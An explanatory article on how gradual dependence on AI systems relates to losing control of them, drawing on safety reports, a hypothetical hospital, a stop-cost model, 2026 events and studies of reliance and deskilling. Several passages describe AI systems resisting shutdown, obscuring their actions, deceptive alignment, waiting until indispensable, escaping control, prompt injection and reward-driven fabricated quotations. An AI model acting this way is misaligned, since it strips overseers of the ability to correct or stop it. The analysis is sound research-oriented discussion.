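# How gradual dependence on AI systems relates to the risk of losing control of them

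## What dependence and loss of control mean

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) roughly means that AI systems act and nobody can direct or stop them. Researchers disagree about how it could happen. Some argue that people and institutions will hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. Others hold that people lose control only when a system does something its makers did not intend, and that heavy reliance on AI merely increases the damage or is not a necessary part of the process.

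Suppose a hospital has for several years used an AI system to read scans, propose drug doses and assign beds. The director may legally switch it off at any time, but doing so would close most of the wards. The radiologists who once read the scans have retired, the younger doctors have never worked without the system, and the paper procedures it replaced are long out of date. The system has made no serious error and has not resisted anyone, yet it is unclear whether the director is in control of it.

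The case is hypothetical, but the literature discusses the same kind of problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough, since an organisation can keep the authority to stop a system and still lack a workable alternative to it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal power to halt AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), discusses two obstacles Kolt identified in earlier work: shutdown may be "costly or impractical" in high-stakes settings, and agents may be able to resist it. The director faces only the first obstacle, and whether that alone can amount to a loss of control depends on how the term is defined.

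### The definitions in the International AI Safety Reports

A common starting point is the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. It defined loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) replaced that last condition with the requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

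Under the 2025 wording, the test is whether a clear path back exists. The hospital has one, since it could hire radiologists, retrain the younger doctors, rewrite the procedures, and run the wards both with and without AI for a few years. Under the 2026 wording, the hospital could have a clear path back and still have lost control, if taking that path would be extremely costly. This brings dependence into the definition. Dependence is reliance on AI so deep that doing without it would be very costly, and when regaining control means switching a system off, much of the cost comes from doing without it.

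A dependent institution has not necessarily lost control, because the definition also requires that the systems operate outside anyone's control. If the hospital's doctors check the proposed doses, notice errors and can have the system corrected, the hospital depends on the system but still controls it. If they approve the doses without checking them, both conditions arguably hold. Part of the dispute over dependence is therefore about wording, since two people may agree on every fact about the hospital and differ only on whether expense belongs in the definition.

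Bengio also distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves difficult to shut down. In passive loss of control, the systems do not resist oversight, but people delegate important decisions to them and stop meaningfully overseeing those decisions. Oversight may lapse because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to follow, or because people trust the system and are not required to check it. Companies and governments may also delegate more than they would like to keep up with rivals.

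Active loss of control can be deliberate. A person could instruct a capable system to resist all interference, either to cause harm or because they believe AI should succeed humanity. Bengio noted that most research has nevertheless focused on unintended active loss of control, and the second edition has the same emphasis. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and describe the passive kind in a footnote, as over-reliance on AI that undermines human control. They name three factors behind the active kind: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them to do so, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. The hospital's system shows no propensity to undermine control. The second edition therefore covers dependence in less detail than the first, although the wording of its definition includes it.

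Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, places dependence more firmly within loss of control. He adopts the 2026 definition and separates its two outcomes. If regaining control is extremely costly, a society needs plans for containing the AI and recovering afterwards. If regaining control is impossible, only earlier investment can help, such as in infrastructure that people can always shut down by hand. He then divides cases of the first kind into adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control, and accidental loss of control, which has systemic causes. The accidental cases include a society that has depended on AI for so long that it has lost survival skills or control over its infrastructure, or can no longer decide collectively to shut the systems off. They also include AI systems that interact too fast for people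 to intervene. This could happen with little dependence, so his accidental category is wider than passive loss of control.

Gruetzemacher reads the 2026 definition as limited to catastrophic and existential risks. On that reading, what happens in a single hospital is far too small to count as loss of control, and the example shows only a mechanism. To meet the definition, the same thing would have to happen in power grids, banks and ministries.

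### Use, delegation and dependence

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing use, delegation and dependence, which are easy to confuse. Use is how much and how often people work with AI. Delegation is handing a task or decision to an AI system, whether or not people can easily take it back. Dependence is measured by how much difficulty or loss stopping would cause people, regardless of how much they use AI.

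People depend on an AI system to the extent that they would struggle without it, however often they use it. A novelist may run a grammar checker over every page and lose no more than an afternoon if it disappears. A water company may use an AI system for only a few hours a year, during floods, and be helpless without it because no engineer remembers how to set the sluices by hand. Adoption figures are plentiful, but they are weak evidence of dependence, which people seldom measure.

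An organisation can also delegate a great deal without becoming dependent. An airline might let an AI system set all its fares but keep a pricing team that sets them unaided for one week every month. It would have delegated the whole decision but could quickly take it back. The pricing team is a fallback, meaning people, skills or systems able to take over a function once the AI is off. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that, for humanity as a whole, delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because humans may still hold effective decision rights, options for replacing the AI, and institutions capable of revising the arrangement. These safeguards can fail separately, as at the hospital, where the director still has the right to decide but no longer has a replacement for the AI.

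### Misbehaviour, misalignment and malfunction

Misbehaviour is anything an AI system does that its developers or users did not intend and would not accept, whatever the cause. One cause is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. Another is pure malfunction, a failure not caused by misalignment, such as a software error that shifts a decimal point in a drug dose.

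Bengio recounts an experiment that gives a simple example of misalignment. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, and at first the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old location. It still navigated the game competently, but it pursued a goal that nobody had meant to give it. Faulty feedback can have a similar effect. In another study, people working under time pressure rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the summaries became more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

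Misalignment and misbehaviour can also occur separately. A misaligned system may behave well for a long time, and Bengio uses the term deceptive alignment for misalignment that is hard to detect because the system appears benign, at least initially. An attacker can also make an aligned system misbehave, e.g., by planting hidden instructions on a website that the system reads, which is called prompt injection. The difference matters for the hospital because engineers who find the misplaced decimal point can correct it and test the correction, but they have less reason to trust a test of a system that may behave differently when someone is watching.

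The safety reports classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, so "malfunction" has a broader meaning there that includes misalignment. Bengio and colleagues still treat loss of control and unreliability separately. Existing systems sometimes produce outputs that nobody wanted, whereas the loss-of-control scenarios would require systems to have much greater capabilities and use them to undermine oversight.

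### Control as the ability to set and achieve goals

All of these definitions concern control over AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that writers on the subject rarely establish what control is. They start from what people want to get done, and define an entity (a person, a company, a government or humanity as a whole) as in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The outcome must not be a foregone conclusion, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Success by luck does not count either, so the winner of a fair lottery was not in control of winning.

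Chin and colleagues derive four requirements from this:

- The entity must be able to set goals, and to re-set them when they fail or stop being worthwhile.
- It needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again.
- It needs requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby for enough capacity to deal with whatever the environment brings. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year.
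- The goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who aim to arrive on time, though it need not care whether they also want to learn the guitar.

In discussing requisite variety, Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do, and count only the latter towards control. The hospital can switch off the AI, but that would mean closing the wards. As long as no director would ever do that, the switch adds nothing to the hospital's control.

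They also express control as a function. For a goal *g* and a system *s*, meaning whatever arrangement of people and tools the entity employs, f(*g*, *s*) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it, and no otherwise. An entity is in control of *g* if f(*g*, *s*) = yes for at least one system available to it. Let *g* be treating the hospital's patients safely. The value is yes for every arrangement that includes the AI and no for every arrangement without it, so the hospital is in control of *g* only as long as the AI works as intended. Let *h* be treating the same patients safely without the AI. The value is no for every available system, so the hospital is not in control of *h*. In these terms, an institution is dependent when it can control a goal only through a single kind of system, and this can be true even while all its everyday results look excellent.

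Their most relevant claim here is that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. If courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can examine, or journals more fake submissions than they can review, they lose some control over their own work, even though no AI system has gained power over them. People also lose capacity when their skills fade after long use of AI assistance. None of this requires superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Under the same framework, people might also keep control over what they care about without directing every AI system, much as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without steering each sheep.

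Under this broad definition, a delivery company that regularly misses its deadlines has lost some control, with or without AI. Chin and colleagues accept that no entity ever has absolute control and that loss of control in their sense has long been possible. The safety reports set a threshold of severity, without which a warning about AI would not identify anything unusual. The framework of Chin and colleagues is more useful for explaining how control is gradually lost than for deciding when it has been lost.

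Other writers reject the idea that people have control to lose. Chin and colleagues cite Lee, who argued in 2021 that people never had it, and Watson and Brezovec, who argued in 2025 that nobody can command a complex social system from outside, only perturb it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who observes a system and intervenes in ways that reliably lead to the desired outcome has control in an imperfect but meaningful sense. Without the word "control", it would be hard to distinguish an institution that can still steer a system from one that cannot.

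### From Erewhon to the 2023 summit

The worry is older than computers. Samuel Butler wrote in a preface to his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) that it grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In the novel, an unnamed author warns his country against machinery. He fears how fast machines are changing, not any machine that already exists, and wants people to check that change "while we can still check it".

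In the chapter *The Machines*, Butler has him continue his treatise with an argument about dependence. To the objection that machines will always be servants, he replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He claims that people would be extinct in six weeks without machines and the knowledge to make new ones. Competition increases this dependence because anyone who neglects machinery falls behind those who improve it. He adds that suddenly withdrawing steam power would cause anarchy rather than restore the world as it was before steam, because steam had allowed the population to grow. He therefore proposes destroying only as much machinery as people can spare, and doing it soon, since delay will make the suffering worse. He also speculates about conscious machines, but this argument depends only on people being unable to give up machinery without serious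 harm.

Gruetzemacher points out that Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, later cited the novel when he wrote about machines taking control. Other founders of the field, such as Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, voiced similar concerns. In 2023, the UK government published its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* to inform the Bletchley Park summit, stating that it did not represent policy. The paper distinguished two factors that could contribute to loss of control. Humans may hand over more and more important decisions until taking them back becomes difficult, and AI systems may actively seek to increase their own influence.

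The paper treats these factors as compatible. If people have already handed over significant control, it will probably be easier for AI systems to gain more. The paper also links dependence to cost, as Butler did, because maintaining or reintroducing human control becomes more expensive as economic production depends more on AI. Its account of handing over control is still mostly about misaligned systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and that organisations keep because they are cheap or effective. A well-behaved system on which people depend completely, like the one in the hospital, is a purer case of handing over control than any the paper describes.

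Dependence and misbehaviour could lead to loss of control in several causal orders:

- Dependence suffices alone. People delegate until taking control back would be extremely costly, and no system misbehaves. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and state as AI replaces human participation, can take this form.
- Dependence comes first and a failure follows. Reliance helps to create a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have or could get enough access and capability to cause loss of control, and misalignment or a pure malfunction then acts as the trigger.
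- Misalignment comes first and waits. A system behaves well until people depend on it too much to remove it.
- Misbehaviour creates the dependence. A system acts so as to make itself hard to do without.
- Misbehaviour needs no dependence. A sufficiently capable system escapes or overpowers human control, although people could have managed perfectly well without it.

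## How reliance on AI grows, hardens and can be reversed

Dependence plays a part in four of these five orders, so it matters how it arises and whether people can undo it. The literature describes it as the result of a series of small decisions, each sensible at the time. A hospital, for example, could become unable to run its wards without AI even though no director intended that.

### Five steps towards dependence

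Suppose the hospital had bought an AI system to read scans some years earlier, when a radiologist still read every scan as well. The system caught a few fractures that the radiologists missed. If the supplier had gone bankrupt then, the hospital would have lost little more than a second opinion.

Then a hospital across town lets its own system read routine scans alone and gives patients their results the same afternoon. Patients and insurers begin to prefer it, and the director follows suit to keep them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for national security policy, treats this pressure as the main cause of what it calls the erosion of control. It argues that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors who accept it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why AI tends to win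 out over human workers. Each human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, and few comparable costs apply to AI.

The third step is reorganisation. Since a reading now takes minutes, the hospital books twice as many scans, turns the old reading room into another scanner suite and assigns beds according to the results. Its radiologists could no longer keep up even if they all went back to reading scans. Hendrycks and colleagues call this self-reinforcing dependence, in which people need more AI to keep up with an operation once AI sets its pace. They expect systems that start with emails and paperwork to go on to run whole departments and supply chains.

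Next the hospital loses its radiologists and their skills, because it does not replace those who retire. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can begin before the AI is good enough to do the work, because firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill once they expect a machine to take it over. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. A medical student who thinks AI will read all scans by the time she qualifies chooses another specialty, and the hospital cuts its training posts for the same reason. If the system then turns out worse than expected, the hospital has to use it anyway, because the people who could have done the work never trained.

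Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI at the fifth step to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption. They expect shutting the systems down to become increasingly disruptive as more livelihoods come to rely on them, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for this sequence in about a page, without data, and make it sound more inevitable than their argument supports. Competition forces others to follow only where the AI is cheaper or better and customers care about the difference. Rules can also ease the pressure. If a health ministry required every hospital to keep some radiologists in practice, no hospital would lose patients to a rival by doing so. But the pressure is strong enough to shape what Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend. They advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate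 AI into military command, despite warning that armed forces could become unable to do without it.

### Legal power and practical ability

The director's legal powers are the same at the fifth step as at the first. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish such powers from the practical ability to intervene. In their analysis, shutdown works if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. Dependence makes the last condition harder to meet.

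Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that affect the ability to intervene:

- whether people can locate the process that is causing the trouble;
- whether they can observe what it does;
- whether someone has effective authority to act;
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the relevant parts;
- how far important functions depend on the system;
- whether an independent fallback exists.

They offer no way to measure these or combine them into a score. The hospital does well on the first four and fails on the last two, so it would pass an inspection that checked only for a working off switch and a named person with authority to use it.

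The remedies they propose are independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures. Independence matters because a backup can share the fault it is supposed to cover. A second AI system from another supplier would protect the hospital if the first supplier went bankrupt. It would help much less if both suppliers' products used the same underlying model and the fault was in that model.

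The more of these steps an organisation has taken, the longer it takes to reverse its dependence. The hospital could cancel a contract in a day and return to its old booking schedule within a few months, but training radiologists takes years, and if the last experienced ones have died, the hospital must first find someone to teach. It would therefore be sensible to start with the slowest part. The hospital would train people while the AI was still running, let them read a growing share of the scans, and only then reduce its use of the system. This is feasible if the hospital is stopping because of a long-term worry, but in an emergency it can rely only on the fallback it has already built.

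### How the cost of stopping changes decisions

A simple rule illustrates why the losses from stopping an AI system matter even when people can still stop it. Let *p* be the chance that the system causes a disaster if it keeps running, *L* the loss from that disaster, and *C* the loss from stopping the system. A decision-maker who compares expected losses stops the system when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*.

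Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm (*L* = 1,000). In the first year, stopping would do 10 units of harm, so the director should stop once the chance of disaster exceeds 1%. After the radiologists have gone, stopping would do 400 units of harm, and the threshold rises to 40%. A credible warning of a 20% chance of disaster would have been ample reason to stop in the first year, but now the director should carry on, even though the director is no more reckless than before and the AI has done nothing to resist. If a fallback cuts the harm from stopping to 50 units, the threshold falls to 5% and the same warning is again enough to justify stopping.

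The rule also helps to explain why organisations let their fallbacks decay. The table compares the cheaper choice with and without one.

| Chance of disaster | Without a fallback (*C* = 400) | With a fallback (*C* = 50) | Saving from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Keep running, expected loss 20 | Keep running, expected loss 20 | 0 |
| 20% | Keep running, expected loss 200 | Stop, cost 50 | 150 |
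| 50% | Stop, cost 400 | Stop, cost 50 | 350 |

As long as everyone believes the chance of disaster is 2%, the fallback saves nothing and its upkeep looks like waste. A manager under pressure from a cheaper competitor will be tempted to cut it. It becomes useful only if the estimate rises, and if it has been cut by then, rebuilding it may take years.

Real decisions differ from the rule in ways that can make dependence more or less dangerous. Dependence usually raises the loss as well as the cost of stopping, since an error does more harm in a system that runs every ward than in one that gives second opinions. If *L* rose to 4,000 while *C* rose to 400, the threshold would be 10%, not 40%. Dependence therefore makes people slower to stop only if the cost of stopping grows faster than the loss.

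Switching off a faulty system may also come too late to prevent all the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people and other systems may already have acted on its outputs. If switching off averts only half the loss, every threshold doubles.

When to stop an AI system also depends on who bears the costs. A company might bear the whole cost of stopping, 50, but only 100 of the 1,000 that a disaster would cost everyone. It would wait until the chance of disaster reached 50%, although society would want it to stop at 5%. A regulator bears little of either cost directly, so it may stop a system too early or too late, depending on whom it listens to.

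### Resistance and the pressure against it

In the process described so far, each step makes the next more likely. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual accounts of AI risk for including only this kind of reinforcing feedback. His main targets are the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by Kasirzadeh, in which AI harms accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

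Jedlička says the first thing they leave out is how people interpret events. People respond to what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. If a bank's customers wrongly believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Likewise, when companies lay people off, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI was the cause. A society could therefore turn against AI well before the harm was severe, or for reasons unrelated to the harm that researchers worry about.

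People also organise to resist automation. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Recently, unions in the creative industries have won rules on AI through strikes and collective bargaining. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different labour protections, regulations and politics. This divergence could make dependence much easier to reverse, because if one country kept its radiologists in practice, other countries could learn from them.

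Several of the processes Jedlička describes would deepen dependence, however. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and income depend on the AI industry and who use their money and political influence to defend it. He also discusses lock-in, where sunk costs and established routines make an early choice hard to reverse. At the hospital, the loyalists might include the software supplier, the technicians who maintain the system, and patients used to same-day results. How people interpret AI can also deepen dependence. In anticipatory disinvestment, for example, people act on a belief about AI and so help make it true.

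Jedlička also accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. That delay matters because the stopping cost is 10 if resistance arrives in the hospital's first year, but 400 if it arrives after the radiologists have gone. Both sides could be right that resistance will occur and still disagree about whether it will come in time.

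Kulveit and colleagues, writing before Jedlička, considered a version of his objection: that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They replied that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. If voters want the state to protect human jobs, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, much as the tobacco industry did for decades. Any success brings them more profit to spend.

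Protective measures can also move the problem elsewhere. Taxing AI companies and supporting the people they displace eases the economic harm, but it leaves citizens dependent on the state for income when the state no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect outright limits on AI to be stopgaps for a similar reason. The more value people give up under a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind those that don't.

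It is therefore too strong to say that Kulveit and colleagues ignore opposition, though they mostly treat it as something that economic and political pressure will overcome. Their own premise does not guarantee this. They describe the links between the economy, culture and the state as indifferent to human values, meaning that the links can carry harmful influence as easily as good influence. If so, the links could also carry resistance from a town meeting to a national legislature. Which way the influence runs is partly an empirical question, and three events of 2026, each from a different stage of dependence, offer some early evidence.

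### The votes against data centers

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Forty of the results went against developers, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected another 13 that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments.

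This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a passive public. It also fits Jedlička's point about interpretation, because the voters' grievances had little to do with losing control of AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. Local anger also reached national politics. Sherrod Brown made data centers a central theme of his campaign for the Senate in Ohio, where 21 of the measures were on the ballot, and he won. The election had other issues, so his victory cannot show how many votes data centers changed, but it is an example of pressure spreading between parts of society in the direction that Kulveit and colleagues emphasise less.

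The votes are weaker evidence that people can reverse dependence than their number suggests. Nine of the 40 results came from non-binding measures. Most of the others concern what developers may build in particular places, and they leave existing data centers running, including more than 200 in Ohio alone. A resident of Piqua, which approved an outright ban, can vote for it and use a chatbot the same evening because the chatbot runs on computers elsewhere. It is easy to refuse a building that nobody relies on yet, and the hospital is in the same position in its first year.

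The votes could still slow the growth of dependence on AI if enough places followed and computing power became scarcer and more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues would expect developers to move to more welcoming towns or to press states to overrule local bans. A month after the vote, it is too early to tell which effect will be larger. Neither effect would restore lost skills or create a fallback in organisations that already rely on AI.

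### Waymo's freeway rides

The halt to freeway rides by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is an example of people stopping a system already in use. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a highway near Burlingame, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway operations. The order applied only to California, but Waymo voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

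The authorities stopped this misbehaviour within the existing rules. The department also required the company to show that it had taken effective corrective action before the restriction could end. The operator must therefore justify restarting the service, and public demand alone is not enough. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in the state. The department had imposed an earlier restriction after similar incidents in May. The problem recurred despite corrective steps, but the first intervention did not weaken the department's ability to intervene again.

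Stopping caused little disruption, which probably explains much of the success. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas. Its cars kept running on city streets, and passengers could take a slower route, call a human driver or drive themselves. In the rule's terms, *C* was low and several fallbacks were already in use for other reasons. The department could act on a hazard that had not yet become a disaster.

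A harder test would be a city where residents had sold their cars, taxi firms had closed and ambulances used the same driving software. The department could issue the same order there, but it would have to weigh the danger in the work zones against the harm to people who could not reach a hospital. The Waymo case therefore supports Jedlička's view that institutions can push back, but it gives no reason to think they could do so as easily once dependence had deepened. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Those industries' safety records show that institutions can adapt to dangerous technology, but not whether they will adapt quickly enough to AI.

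### Chinese models in American companies

The third case concerns technology that companies have already built into their products. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run or modify on their own computers (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones. The chairmen warn that technology that is cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on and even harder to replace.

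According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the warning was that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword is more limited. It refers to years and billions when describing how foreign technology generally becomes embedded, and gives earlier examples. For AI, it says that replacing the modified versions of a model "can take months of work". The two estimates may be compatible, since a change that takes one company months could take a whole economy years. But neither measures the cost of removal, and the chairmen have a political case to make against China.

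Their main precedent is telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The episode closely matches the early steps towards dependence, and the official response came after the cost of stopping had risen. It also shows that a government can reverse an entrenched choice if it is willing to pay. The $5 billion bill was large, but far less serious for the United States than losing control of AI systems would be.

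Apart from cost, AI models may be harder to remove than radio equipment because their copies are hard to trace. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that other companies buy without knowing its origin. The authorities would then struggle to locate the process they want to stop, which is the first item on Sienicki and Sienicki's list. The original developer cannot switch off all the copies either, because users hold their own.

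The case is much weaker evidence about whether companies could do without AI. Carriers that removed Huawei's equipment replaced it and kept running mobile networks, and a company that drops a Chinese model will most likely install an American one. The committee's recommendations begin with building an American alternative. That would make companies less dependent on Chinese developers, whose licences have begun to require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It would not preserve the human skills that AI replaces, and a cheap domestic model might speed up their loss. Political resistance does exist here, as Jedlička expects, but national rivalry channels it into more AI from a different country, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues predict.

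## What studies show about reliance, skills and oversight

Researchers have studied whether people who use AI keep their own judgement and skills, and whether they keep checking the AI's work. At the hypothetical hospital, the legal power to switch off the system became useless once nobody had the skills to take over. If something similar is happening in real workplaces, these studies should show its early stages.

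### How often users hand over their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values.

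In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest when they otherwise wouldn't. Or it might draft a public comment for them that misstates their view.

Situational disempowerment is different from dependence. Someone who could not get through a working day without Claude might still have accurate beliefs and act on their own values. Sharma and colleagues accept that losing a skill does not necessarily disempower people, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Someone might also come away with a false belief from a single conversation they could easily have skipped.

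Researchers can rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential exists when an AI confirms a user's delusion, which could distort their view of reality, and when users ask it to decide what is right or wrong or let it make or script personal decisions. Sharma and colleagues also recorded four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, personal vulnerability, and reliance. Reliance is the closest of these to dependence, and they rated it severe when a user seemed unable to function without the AI.

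AI models, not people, read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated moderate would count as a match if the model rated it mild or severe. The small model discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

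Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Some moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted on the AI's guidance in ways that did not fit their values. Many of those who acted had sent a message the AI drafted and then regretted it. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice seldom return to the same conversation to say so. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

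The study classified 3,850 conversations, about one in 390 of the sample, as showing moderate or severe reliance. In roughly a quarter of these, the user's friends, family or therapists were absent, estranged or rejected, leaving the user without other support if Claude became unavailable. The study cannot show whether these users lost their other support because of the AI or turned to the AI because they had already lost it.

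Sharma and colleagues then looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

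The cause of the rise is unclear. It roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months, and a release alone should have produced a sudden jump. People also talked to Claude more about personal matters, but the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Alternatively, only the mix of rated conversations may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people give a thumbs down for them, and troubled personal conversations become a larger share of the rated conversations. The measured rate would then rise even if nobody used Claude differently, so the trend is weak evidence that reliance is deepening.

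Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their ratings fell below average when they had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. This is a problem for Jedlička's argument that people will push back, because users who are satisfied with a conversation have no reason to object to it.

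### Doctors' skills when the AI is switched off

Losing a skill matters for control if people would need that skill to take a job back from an AI system. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where an AI system can mark suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. Clinics can switch the system off and count what doctors find without it. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

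Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI into routine practice. The sample was 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 experienced endoscopists. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

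The fall is large for so short a period, but the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after its introduction. For example, if doctors came to use the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have fewer adenomas, and the unaided detection rate would drop without any loss of skill. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

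A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

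Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The patients in the final phase were older, and older patients have more polyps. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the less experienced doctors' gain in the final phase disappeared. They found no evidence that a period with AI had made either group better or worse at working without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring.

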